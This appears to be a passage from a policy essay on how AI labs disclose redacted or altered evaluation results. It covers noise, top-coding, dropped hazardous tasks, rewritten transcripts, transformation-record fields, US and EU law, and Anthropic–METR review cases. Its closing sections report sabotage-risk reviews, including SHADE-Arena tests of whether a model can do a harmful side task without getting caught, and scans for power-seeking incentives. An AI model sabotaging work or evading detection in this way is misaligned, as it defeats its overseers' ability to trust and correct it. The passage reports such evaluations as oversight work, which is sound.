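Readers can still see how capable the model is in the area as a whole. Noise of scale 2 pushes a true count of 31 below the alarm level of 24 only about 1.5 per cent of the time. If the lab publishes 32.4 and states the scale, readers can be fairly confident that the true count is between 27 and 38, a range entirely above the alarm level.

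The guarantee weakens as the number of differing records grows. For a difference of *k* records, the factor is *e*^(*k*ε). Scores of 31 and 23 tasks differ by eight records, so the factor is *e*^4, or about 55, which is high enough to let a reader tell them apart. To reduce the factor for eight tasks to 1.65, the lab would need an ε of 0.0625 and a scale of 16. On the 40-task test, one draw in twenty would then change the score by more than 48 tasks.

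Differential privacy is designed to protect individual records while leaving overall findings visible. In Dwork's well-known example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who reads it decides that a particular smoker is a higher risk. The insurer would have done so whether or not that smoker took part, so the study hasn't breached anyone's privacy under differential privacy's definition. A lab with a dangerous result wants to hide the equivalent of the link between smoking and cancer. The model's high ability shows up in most of the 40 records, so a guarantee about one record at a time can't hide it.

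Noise is still useful to a lab that has announced the threshold determination and wants to protect the exact score or the outcomes of individual tasks. It needs to follow a few rules:

- It should draw the noise once and use the same noisy figure everywhere. If the system card, the blog post and the risk report each contain a fresh draw, readers can average the three, and the total ε rises to 1.5.
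- It should not redraw because it dislikes the result. A lab that kept drawing until the count fell below 24 would succeed after about 66 attempts on average, which takes a computer no time at all. An outside party could make the draw instead.
- It should say how the noise adds to the ordinary uncertainty of a short test. For 31 out of 40, the standard error from having only 40 tasks is about 2.6 tasks. With the noise it is about 3.9.

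### Secret and published parameters

The US Census Bureau has tried both keeping its methods partly secret and publishing them. For the 2010 census, it swapped the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. It kept the swapping rate secret because an intruder who knew the rate would also know how likely a suspicious-looking record was to be genuine. But researchers couldn't tell how much the swapping had distorted the tables they were using, or correct for it.

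For 2020 the Bureau switched to noise based on differential privacy and published its code and parameters. The total ε for the redistricting tables was 19.61, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. This is far above the lab's 0.5, but it covers an enormous number of tables rather than one count. Anyone who thought the protection too weak, or the noise too damaging to small towns, could argue so from the Bureau's own figures.

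The Bureau could publish so much because Laplace noise and similar methods protect data even when the method is public. An intruder who knows the distribution, the scale and the code still doesn't know which random value was drawn. A lab should prefer methods with this property. If a blurred score is safe only while the blurring method is secret, honest readers can't use the score, and the protection ends once someone reveals the method.

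### Dropping tasks from the score

A figure can also change if the lab removes tasks from the published version of the test because they are too hazardous. Suppose area B contains 10 such tasks, and the model solved 9 of them. Removing them lowers its score from 31 out of 40 (77.5 per cent) to 22 out of 30 (73 per cent).

The score drops by only four percentage points, even though the removed tasks are the most important part of the test and the model solved 90 per cent of them. A reader who remembers that the alarm level is 24 tasks will see that the model solved 22 and conclude that it didn't reach that level. If the lab scaled the alarm level in proportion, the level for 30 tasks would be 18, which the model exceeded.

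Even scaling doesn't help when a model is close to the alarm level. Suppose the alarm level is 60 per cent and a model solved 25 of the 40 tasks, or 62.5 per cent. If the lab removes the same 10 tasks, 9 of which the model solved, the score falls to 16 out of 30, or 53 per cent. That is below the alarm level, even though the lab hasn't altered any answers.

The easiest solution is to keep all the tasks in the score and leave only the text of the hazardous ones out of the report. A lab can count all 40 tasks and publish the wording of 30. If it has a reason to publish the score on just those 30, it should say how many tasks it dropped and why, and it should use the full set to determine whether the model crosses the threshold. It can't publish both exact scores and still protect the result on the hazardous tasks, since anyone can subtract 22 out of 30 from 31 out of 40 and get 9 out of 10.

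Mistakes with missing data have a similar effect. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a survey on model use as negative. METR considered this a significant issue and also thought the sample was too small. Nothing in its account suggests that Anthropic meant to hide anything. But one answer matters a lot in a small survey. "None of 10 said yes" is a stronger result than "none of 9 said yes, and one didn't answer", because the missing person may have been the one with doubts.

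### Rewritten transcripts and substitute tasks

A lab that wants to show how its model behaved on a hazardous task can replace dangerous names and quantities with placeholders, or rewrite the whole exchange in safer terms. Both methods can mislead readers about the model's capabilities. Suppose the model proposed a method that wouldn't work, then corrected itself after a hint from the tester. If the rewritten version says only that the model described a working method, it omits the failure and the hint, and the model looks more capable than it was. A placeholder can make the model look less capable than it was. For example, replacing an exact temperature hides the fact that the model knew something few people know.

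The lab should label the transcript as rewritten, say what kinds of details it changed, and leave unchanged everything that affects the grade, such as the number of attempts, any refusals and any help from the tester. It should grade the original, not the rewritten version. If a language model did the rewriting, someone with access to the original should compare the two, because language models tend to improve clumsy answers without being asked. The lab should also say whether the transcript is typical or the best of many.

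A lab might publish substitute tasks, such as questions about a harmless microbe in place of the real ones about a dangerous one, so that readers can see what sort of test it was. If the substitutes are easier than the originals, readers will underestimate how significant the real result is. If they are just as hard, anyone with access to the released model can run them and get a decent estimate of its score on the real tasks with safeguards off, which is the number the lab was withholding. The safeguards probably won't interfere, because the substitute questions are about a harmless microbe.

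So a lab protecting that score should publish only a few substitutes, too few to measure anything with. It should label them as substitutes and say whether they are about as hard as the originals.

### Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic provided a real example of a blurred figure next to an alarm level in August 2026. The figure was how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, for which its safety policy sets a threshold. Under the version in force since July, as summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

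Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July. It states that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic also gave METR a private version to review. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate in that version just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

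METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that calling the result roughly 2 would have been more informative than calling it less than 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold at the time.

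The public wording can be defended. The figure of 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic's best guess was that the true figure was, if anything, lower than its central estimate. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic also hedged in the public version, saying that the threshold had not been met but that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.

METR's argument is still the stronger one. "Not yet by a factor of 2" describes a very wide range that ends at the alarm level, so a reader in August could not tell whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.4. The wording also presented an uncertain estimate as a definite "not yet". Reporting a general loss of confidence is a poor substitute for telling readers that the estimate was just below the alarm level and might be above it. Anthropic could have written that its central estimate was slightly below 2 and that the true figure might plausibly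 be higher. It is hard to see how a rival developer could have used that information.

Secrecy doesn't explain the choice very well either. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review, but the 1.97 and the private wording are now public. Perhaps the figure and the wording were more sensitive in August than in November, but Anthropic would have to argue that.

The company's published reply answered a complaint about the evidence METR couldn't publish, but not the complaint about the August wording. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details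 that could help other labs go faster.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) handles a similar figure differently. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. This range also straddles the alarm level, but readers know it is wide because the evaluators were unsure, since the evaluators said so. A lab that publishes a wide range should likewise say how much of the width comes from uncertainty and how much it added on purpose.

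Even the more exact part of METR's estimate depended on choices that readers need to know about. A composite of many benchmarks gave a speed-up of about 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that the interval doesn't cover the choice of which models to include, and that other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. Leaving out unreleased models has much the same effect as leaving out the hazardous tasks.

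The uncertainty is too large to tell whether the true speed-up in July was above or below 2, and METR's October estimate can't settle it because the speed-up may have changed in three months. But Anthropic's threshold is met if the company expects a doubling, even if it hasn't measured one, and the statement "not yet by a factor of 2" didn't cover what it expected. In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

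## What should a notice of withholding or alteration say?

A short note beside "not yet by a factor of 2" could have told readers in August that Anthropic had a more exact estimate and was publishing a looser one. Such a note is a transformation record, which is published metadata on what a lab withheld or altered, how, and why. A full record has ten fields. All of them help honest readers, but most also give an intruder useful information.

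No standard prescribes these ten fields for AI evaluations. Most are adapted from existing rules at statistical offices, US government agencies or AI evaluators, as the last column shows.

| Field | What an honest reader gains | What an intruder might gain | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Doesn't mistake a gap for a test the lab never ran | A reason to start looking | Freedom-of-information law |
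| Place | Knows which claims rest on hidden evidence | The subject of the protected item | Freedom-of-information law |
| Operation | Knows how to read what is left | Usually nothing new | Official statistics |
| Reason | Can judge whether the lab is protecting the public or itself | A hint that the content is useful | Freedom-of-information and AI law |
| Extent | Can tell one missing number from a missing chapter | Clues to a name or a method | Freedom-of-information law |
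| Parameters | Can work out which values are possible | The same range of values | Official statistics |
| Direction of change | Knows whether the model looks safer than it is | A much narrower range | None |
| Effect on the conclusions | Knows how far to trust the report | The result itself, if the lab hasn't announced it | AI evaluation guidance |
| Approval and checking | Knows who is responsible and whether an outsider saw the original | Names of people who know the secret | Freedom-of-information law; AI evaluation guidance |
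| Review date | Can hold the lab to a date | How long a weakness may stay open | Official statistics |

### Existence and place

Readers can't ask about missing material if they don't know it is missing. To prevent this, US freedom-of-information law says that when a federal agency releases a document with passages removed, it must show how much it removed and which of the law's nine exemptions it relied on. If technically feasible, it must mark this where each passage used to be. The US Department of Justice's *Segregating and Marking Documents for Release* advises agencies to black out, bracket or draw a box around the removed text rather than "white out" the text, which makes it hard to see how much is gone and from where.

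An agency starts from an existing document, but a lab usually writes a new public report and can omit a result without deleting anything. A lab should therefore put the mark where a reader would expect to find the result, such as in a table cell or in the paragraph that describes the test.

A notice that says where a result was withheld or altered also reveals the result's subject. For example, a mark in the area B row shows an intruder that the protected item concerns area B. The lab can give a broader location, such as "the biology chapter", but readers then can't tell which of the chapter's claims depend on evidence they haven't seen.

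Agencies may omit the mark if it "would harm an interest protected by the exemption" they are using. The US Department of Justice gives the example of an ongoing investigation, where showing the amount removed or mentioning the law-enforcement exemption could interfere with the case when read alongside the rest of the page. It expects such situations to be rare. Agencies can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, but a lab that did this would not be giving notice at all.

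### What the lab did to the figure

A dash in a table of scores can mean that the lab withheld the score, skipped the test, threw out a faulty result, or had a text-only model that couldn't take a test with images. Statistical offices use codes to tell such cases apart. SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), a set of standards for sending statistics between organisations, includes a *Code list for Observation Status* (2025). In that list, Q marks a value that an office has suppressed, M marks a value that cannot exist, and U marks one of low reliability. O covers missing values for which the office gives no breakdown of reasons. A plain dash in a system card is equivalent to O, and a lab that has withheld a score should use something equivalent to Q.

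The list also has codes that suit alterations. If a lab merges two areas, it could use K for the data included in another category and W for the category that absorbed them. R, which SDMX added in November 2025, marks a total that leaves out one or more of its usual parts. A lab could use it for a score that excludes the ten most hazardous tasks.

Learning how a result was altered rarely helps an intruder much, since anyone can see, for example, that "24 or more" is a cut-off. Rewritten transcripts are an exception, because a good rewrite looks like an original until the lab labels it, but readers still need the label.

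### Reasons for the public and reasons for reviewers

Statistical offices give each other much more detailed reasons for confidentiality than they give the public. SDMX's *Code list for Confidentiality Status* (2025) has separate codes for a cell with too few contributors (A), a cell that one unit dominates (O), a cell that two units dominate (T), and a cell that fails a p-percent or similar rule (M). An office can attach these codes only to an actual value, so only partner organisations that receive the value learn exactly why it is confidential. If the office suppresses the value, the cell no longer contains anything to protect. Its confidentiality code becomes F, for "free", and its status becomes Q, which shows the public only that the value was suppressed.

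SDMX doesn't explain this rule, but it makes sense as a protection. If a blank cell carried the code for dominance by one firm, a reader would know that any good estimate of the cell was also a good estimate of that firm's figure. The codes for secondary suppressions, D and S, would be just as revealing in a public table, because readers could see which cells an office left blank only to protect other cells. The list also has vaguer codes, including N for data that an organisation restricts for an unknown reason and P for "non-statistical secrecy arrangements". A narrower code for military secrecy is still listed but deprecated.

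A lab could choose its public reason for withholding or altering a result from a short fixed list, such as misuse, security, trade secrets and test integrity, and give the detailed reason to reviewers who see the original. Listing "misuse" would still hint that the lab found something that could be misused, but nothing more specific.

Short public reasons are weak because a lab can apply them to anything. US courts have dealt with this problem in Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) cases since *Vaughn v. Rosen* in 1973. If a requester sues, the agency usually has to justify each removal in an itemised list called a Vaughn index. According to FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices*, the index should let a court decide rationally, without seeing the material, whether the agency must release it. Readers of a redacted system card similarly have to judge the removals without seeing what was removed.

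The Code of Federal Regulations' *Vaughn index* lists what an entry may contain: the document's date, originator and title, the number of pages the agency reviewed, released and denied, the exemption it claims, and its justification. Under the same rule, requesters have no right to an index while the agency is handling their request. So most people who receive redacted documents get only the marks on the page, and the agency gives detailed reasons once someone sues.

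Judges have rejected weak justifications for withholding. The US Department of Justice's *Vaughn Index*, a digest of rulings, describes a 2012 case in which a court ordered the Federal Communications Commission to amend its index because the index relied on "conclusory assertions". In another case, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that the Justice Department's own affidavits mostly failed to describe each withheld item in enough detail. The agency carries the burden of proof, but the department's *Litigation Considerations Part 2* notes that courts often give weight to an agency's prediction of harm, especially on national security.

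By this standard, "We withhold the score to prevent misuse" is conclusory. "The exact score would help someone choose between models for harmful work in area B" is better, because a reader can dispute it. For example, the reader might object that a malicious user who knows the model passed the alarm level already knows enough to choose it. A lab that expects this objection will have to think harder about whether it needs to withhold the score.

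### Extent, parameters and direction

For scores, a lab can easily report how much it withheld, for example by saying that it left out two of the eight figures in a table. For text, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, gives a good example. Its sample report includes an invented question about modifying a pathogen, with the dangerous parts blanked out. One gap in the model's answer is labeled "4 REDACTED PROTOCOL STEPS - approx. 600 words". A note adds that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty and that its level of technical detail is typical of the test. Readers can see that the task required a long, specific answer, even though they can't follow the steps.

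The sample also shows that a label can easily reveal part of what was withheld. The blanked organism is a "pathogen" in the question and a "viral pathogen" in the answer, so the second label narrows down what the first one hid. A black box as long as the organism's name would narrow it further. A lab should give the number of items withheld or a rounded word count, and use the same label for the same thing throughout.

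Parameters are the operation's settings, meaning the cut-off, the band edges, the rounding base or the noise scale. For a rewritten transcript, they are the kinds of detail the lab changed. For a shortened test, McCaslin and colleagues ask how many items the evaluators used, how many the full test has, and how the evaluators chose the subset. If the lab fixed the parameters before it saw the score, publishing them shouldn't help an intruder narrow down the score beyond the range the lab has already accepted.

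The direction of a change is harder to disclose safely. Honest readers want to know whether an altered figure makes the model look more or less capable than it is, because a lab that always erred on the reassuring side would mislead them. But even one word about direction can give away a lot:

- Suppose the lab prints "about 30" for area B, rounded to the nearest ten. Ten scores fit, from 25 to 34. If the lab adds that rounding lowered the figure, only 31, 32, 33 and 34 remain.
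- Suppose it prints 32.4 after adding noise that is usually under 6. The true score is probably between 27 and 38. If the lab adds that the noise raised the figure, the range shrinks to 27–32.
- Suppose it drops the ten hazardous tasks and prints 22 out of 30. If it adds that dropping them lowered the percentage, the model must have solved more than 73 per cent of the dropped tasks, which means at least eight of the ten. The true number is nine.

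The last case is the worst, because the lab removed those tasks to protect that very result.

A lab can avoid the problem by stating which way its rule moves scores in general, instead of which way it moved a particular score. If the lab says "We always round down," readers know that the exact score is never lower than the printed one, and they could have worked out the resulting range from the rule anyway. Noise and ordinary rounding can move a figure either way, and a lab that uses them should say only that. If the lab has already announced whether the model reached the alarm level, it can add whether the exact and printed figures fall on the same side of that level.

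### Effect on the conclusions

Anthropic's test for a "significantly redacted" risk report applies to the report as a whole. In a transformation record, a similar test applies to each item. The record needs to state whether the lab relied on the withheld item in reaching its conclusion, and whether a reader of the public version could reach the same conclusion without it.

McCaslin and colleagues show how a lab might answer the question about reliance. Their sample report ranks its sources of evidence as primary, important, supporting or minor. One source ranked as important is unpublished testing of 12 threat scenarios, which the imaginary developer can't describe in detail because of information hazards. The developer says the testing confirmed its decision not to raise the risk level.

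On its own, that sentence requires readers to put a lot of trust in the developer. It is more useful alongside another part of the sample, where the developer lists, before testing, five findings that would worry it and commits to raising the risk level if at least three occur. One of the five is a "major" increase in threat in four or more of the internal scenarios. Readers can judge whether the rule is sensible without seeing the scenarios. The rule leaves the developer less room to change the standard after seeing the results, though it doesn't prove that the developer applied it honestly.

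Explaining how a withheld result affected the lab's conclusion can reveal the result if the lab hasn't announced whether the model crossed the threshold. For example, an intruder who reads "Our other evidence was reassuring, but the withheld score changed our conclusion" can be almost certain that the score was concerning. Before the lab fills in this field, it therefore has to decide whether to publish its finding on the threshold.

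Labs will be tempted to write "no effect on our conclusions" every time. They can test the claim with little effort by giving the public version to a qualified colleague who hasn't seen the results and asking what they conclude. If the colleague's conclusion differs from the lab's, the omission is material and the record should say so.

### Approval, checking and review

When a US agency denies a request for records, the law requires it to give the name and title or position of each person responsible for the denial. A lab could give only the role, since a public list of people who know a dangerous result would help anyone planning to bribe or hack them. Readers most need to know whether the person who approved the omission also decides when the model goes on sale.

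STREAM relies on outside checking for items that a lab can't publish. It has 28 criteria, each worth up to one point, and McCaslin and colleagues don't deduct points for leaving out sensitive information on two conditions. The developer must explicitly confirm in the report that it shared that specific information with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party must supply a statement about it. This applies to methods of defeating safeguards and to elicitation work that the developer could show was thorough only by publishing sensitive details.

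The standard doesn't specify what the outside party's statement has to cover. "We received the full results" is a much weaker assurance than "We examined the full results and agree with the developer's conclusion", so a record should state which one the outside party gave.

Official statistics offer a strict model for the review date. Under SDMX guidelines (2015), embargoed data must become public when the embargo expires. The sender can attach the expiry time to an individual figure, along with a list of organisations that may see it earlier. A lab could handle a jailbreak the same way, giving the details to certain institutes now and to everyone on a fixed date.

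For knowledge that stays dangerous, a lab can promise only to reconsider publishing it by a certain date and to announce the decision. A review date or a publication date may help an attacker a little. If a lab says it will publish a jailbreak in June, an attacker can guess that the lab expects the fix to take until then.

### What California, New York and the EU require

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) allows redactions only on a few grounds, such as trade secrets and public safety. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

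The law doesn't define "character", so "Numerical results, withheld for public safety" would probably be enough, though it tells readers little beyond what was done and why. The law doesn't require the developer to show anyone the retained original, although the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations. Any review date a lab sets should fall within the five-year retention period, while the original still exists.

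The bigger gap is that the duty to describe redactions may not apply to the most common kind of omission. The law requires only summaries, and a developer that leaves the area B score out of its summary hasn't obviously redacted anything, because the score was never in the document. The duty also doesn't clearly apply to a rounded score or a rewritten transcript. The ban on misleading statements might cover those, subject to its good-faith exception.

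New York's RAISE Act will soon contain almost the same rules. The original act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, was stricter on this point. It required large developers to make unredacted versions of their safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature when she signed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed these amendments on 27 March 2026, and that they take effect on 1 January 2027 and bring the act into line with California's.

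As introduced in January, the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's redaction clause nearly word for word, including the exception and the five years. It drops the duty to make unredacted protocols available to state authorities, but it lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could use this power to require a fuller notice without another act. Under the bill, a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it would be hard to argue that a report with an undescribed redaction complies.

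Companies can use the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they are following the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter commits these providers to publishing summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material to keep their safeguards effective or protect sensitive commercial information. The chapter has no provision for marking or explaining what they removed, although the EU's AI Office receives the full model report.

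The texts differ most on when a publisher may stay silent about the removal itself.

| Text | What the publisher must say | When it may say less | Who else may see the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Character and justification | Where the concerns behind the redaction require it | No automatic recipient |
| RAISE Act as amended | The same | The same | No automatic recipient |
| EU Code | Nothing about individual removals | Not applicable | The AI Office |
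| US freedom-of-information law | Amount and exemption, marked in place | Where the mark itself would do harm | A judge, if the requester sues |

Under California's wording, the description may shrink as the concern grows. The law sets no minimum, so a developer could argue that some concerns permit no description at all. By contrast, freedom-of-information law requires the agency to include each mark unless that mark would cause harm. For instance, an agency could leave out the exemption and still show how much it removed. If the requester sues, the agency has to defend its choice before a judge who decides the matter afresh.

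American law is even stricter about opinions, policy statements and staff manuals, which agencies must make available without waiting for a request. The US Code requires the agency to explain the justification for a deletion "fully in writing", and the harm exception applies only to marking how much was deleted. A lab's system card is more like these documents than like a reply to a request, so labs could reasonably borrow this rule. Some reasons would still be too sensitive to explain fully in public, but the lab could explain those fully to an outside reviewer.

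None of the three AI texts requires a developer to show where it removed material or how much it removed. They also don't require it to publish the parameters or direction of an alteration, explain whether the missing material affects the conclusions, name whoever approved or checked the omission, or set a review date.

### A notice for area B at three levels of detail

Suppose the lab decides to announce that the model reached the alarm level of 24 in area B and to protect only the exact score. It top-codes that score. To keep readers from calculating the score by subtraction, it also withholds the safeguards-off total and leaves out the row totals.

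| Tasks solved out of 40 in each area | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Area A | 12 | 3 |
| Area B | 24 or more† | 6 |
| Area C | 9 | 2 |
| Total | Withheld† | 11 |

The shortest useful notice fits under the table:

> † Altered or withheld to protect public safety.

Readers can tell from this notice that results were withheld or altered, where and why, and they can see from the cells what was done. The notice would probably meet California's requirements. But readers can't tell why the total is missing, or whether the lab used the exact score to decide that the model had reached the alarm level.

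A paragraph can answer both questions:

> † We replaced the exact area B score with a minimum, and withheld the total because readers could use it to calculate the exact score. The exact score could help someone choose between models for harmful work in this area. The model has reached our alarm level of 24 in area B. We used the exact score and all 40 tasks to decide this.

The full record could go in an appendix:

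| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Existence | We altered one figure in this table and withheld another. We also left out the row totals. |
| Place | Area B with safeguards off; the total with safeguards off; the row totals. |
| Operation | Top-coding of the area B score. Suppression of the totals. |
| Reason | Public safety. The exact score could help someone choose between models for harmful work in area B. The totals would reveal that score. |
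| Extent | Two of the eight figures in the table, plus the row totals. We dropped no tasks from any score. |
| Parameters | The cut-off is 24. We chose it before testing and would print "24 or more" for any score from 24 to 40. We withhold these totals whatever the scores. |
| Direction of change | The exact score may be higher than 24 but is not lower. |
| Effect on the conclusions | Readers can see that the model reached the alarm level. They cannot judge how far it exceeded that level, which matters if our safeguards fail. |
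| Approval and checking | Our head of safety policy, who does not decide on releases, approved these changes. An outside reviewer saw all 40 graded answers and agrees that the model solved at least 24 tasks. |
| Review date | We will reconsider by December 2027, or when we release a successor if that is sooner, and will announce our decision. |

An intruder who reads the full record can narrow the score to between 24 and 40, the same range the table alone gives. Comparing the two columns, as in the earlier example, gives an estimate of 24 to 27, which is too low. The extra detail is safe because the lab has already announced that the model reached the alarm level. If the lab wanted to keep that secret too, the entries for the parameters, direction, effect and checking would each reveal it, as would the "24 or more" in the table.

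## What have labs and outside reviewers disclosed about redactions?

Most of the public record comes from Anthropic and METR, the evaluator that disputed Anthropic's "factor of 2" wording. Anthropic has published several risk reports with passages removed, and has let METR read unpublished text and comment publicly on it. Nearly all of these cases concern sabotage, in which a model works against the organisation using it, or automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. The record on biological weapons and cyberattacks is smaller and of a different kind.

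| Text METR worked on | What readers can't see | Reason given | Effect on METR's conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Small technical passages | Misuse; commercial sensitivity | Two pieces of hidden evidence mattered |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Five passages | Intellectual property (four); public safety (one) | Not large |
| Automated-research chapter of Anthropic's risk report, February 2026 | Internal tests, monitoring and survey data, except in summary | No marked redactions to explain | METR did not review the omissions |
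| METR's own assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Could speed up other developers | Large |

### The 2025 pilot and METR's four criteria

Anthropic (2025) disclosed at the front of its pilot sabotage report that it had removed some text, either because the text could have helped people misuse AI or because it contained commercial secrets that the public would have gained too little from seeing. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not completely negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic treated the report as practice for more capable models, and nothing in the company's safety policy depended on it yet. METR, an internal review team and Anthropic's technical staff more broadly could read the full text, and Anthropic asked METR and the internal team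 whether the redactions were appropriate.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) answered under four headings:

- **Scope:** the general nature and extent of the redactions.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
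- **Materiality:** whether any redaction bore on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found that the removed passages were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of internal research. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every removal where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact without revealing what was removed. Only someone who has compared both versions can give that assurance.

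METR agreed that each removal fit one of the two stated reasons and that competitors would plausibly benefit from seeing the removed passages. It thought publishing any of them would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have done harm.

The materiality question led to a change in the report. Anthropic had withheld the evidence it used to rule out a dramatic jump in capability from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, or from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. METR needed this evidence to judge how capable Opus 4 was and whether the report's findings applied to Opus 4.1, so it recommended that Anthropic summarise it. In the final version, Anthropic discloses that it gave METR some details of how Opus 4.1 differed and an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" behind Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms.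 Readers still can't see the estimate, but they know what kind of evidence it is, which claim it supports and who has seen it.

METR's materiality criterion, as worded, is too narrow. It covers redacted information behind METR's disagreements, but readers have at least as much reason to ask about redacted information behind its agreements. In practice, METR disclosed more than the criterion requires. It said that it had relied on redacted information to accept that the findings applied to Opus 4.1, and it identified the compute estimate and the model differences as the only redactions material to its assessment.

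The marks in the report covered only text that Anthropic had written and then removed. METR also received material that was never in the report, including sample data from alignment tests and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. Anthropic said in the report that it was leaving out the autonomy evidence. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's responses.

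### Five footnotes and two corrected labels

Anthropic gave a reason for each redaction in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five removed passages, each with its own footnote. Four footnotes cite "intellectual property protection" and one cites "public safety reasons".

METR had read the passages and disagreed with two of the labels. One of the four "intellectual property" passages contained no intellectual property, although METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought the public safety label should have read "public safety and operational security reasons".

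Both corrections help readers without revealing what the passages contained. Commercial sensitivity is much broader than intellectual property, since it can include anything a company would rather its competitors didn't know. Adding operational security suggests that the redaction also protects the company's own defences. Neither original label looks like an attempt to deceive, but two of the five labels needed correcting in a document that Anthropic had sent to an outside reviewer. Readers of an unreviewed report have no way to find such mistakes.

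METR thought that disclosing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding of the risk, though it believed some information in one of them could be released with little downside. The redacted text didn't have a large influence on METR's conclusions.

METR's private correspondence with Anthropic is harder to assess. METR asked more than two dozen questions about the report, and Anthropic's answers included information that the report doesn't contain. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave each piece out. But it did note where the answers had affected its views, and a few of these notes reveal a good deal:

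- METR originally objected that Anthropic hadn't analysed why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR withdrew the objection. Readers know that an explanation exists but not what it is.
- Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them, and that staff had done a basic check that these didn't look more worrying than the rest. Partly because of such details, METR downgraded a significant issue to a minor one.
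- Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse than reported. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work without getting caught.

The SHADE-Arena case is the most troubling of these, even though the error made the model look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic published a dangerous-capability result that it privately thought was too high. It had removed nothing, so there was no redaction to mark. A statistical office would have marked the result with the code for low reliability, but readers had to find the warning in an outside review. METR sensibly became slightly less worried about the model's ability to sabotage work unnoticed and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught.

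### The February 2026 risk report

A report can rely heavily on unpublished evidence without containing any redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the automated research chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the first under the current version of Anthropic's safety policy. According to the review, Anthropic had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the chapter's argument relied substantially on internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and an internal survey on model use, and the report only summarised the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. As with the private correspondence, METR didn't review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate.

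METR found that the chapter did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the survey's small sample, it criticised the framing and coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Most of these criticisms concern the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and publishing more survey data wouldn't have fixed them. The chapter had no visible redactions, whereas the pilot report, whose main conclusion METR agreed with, had many.

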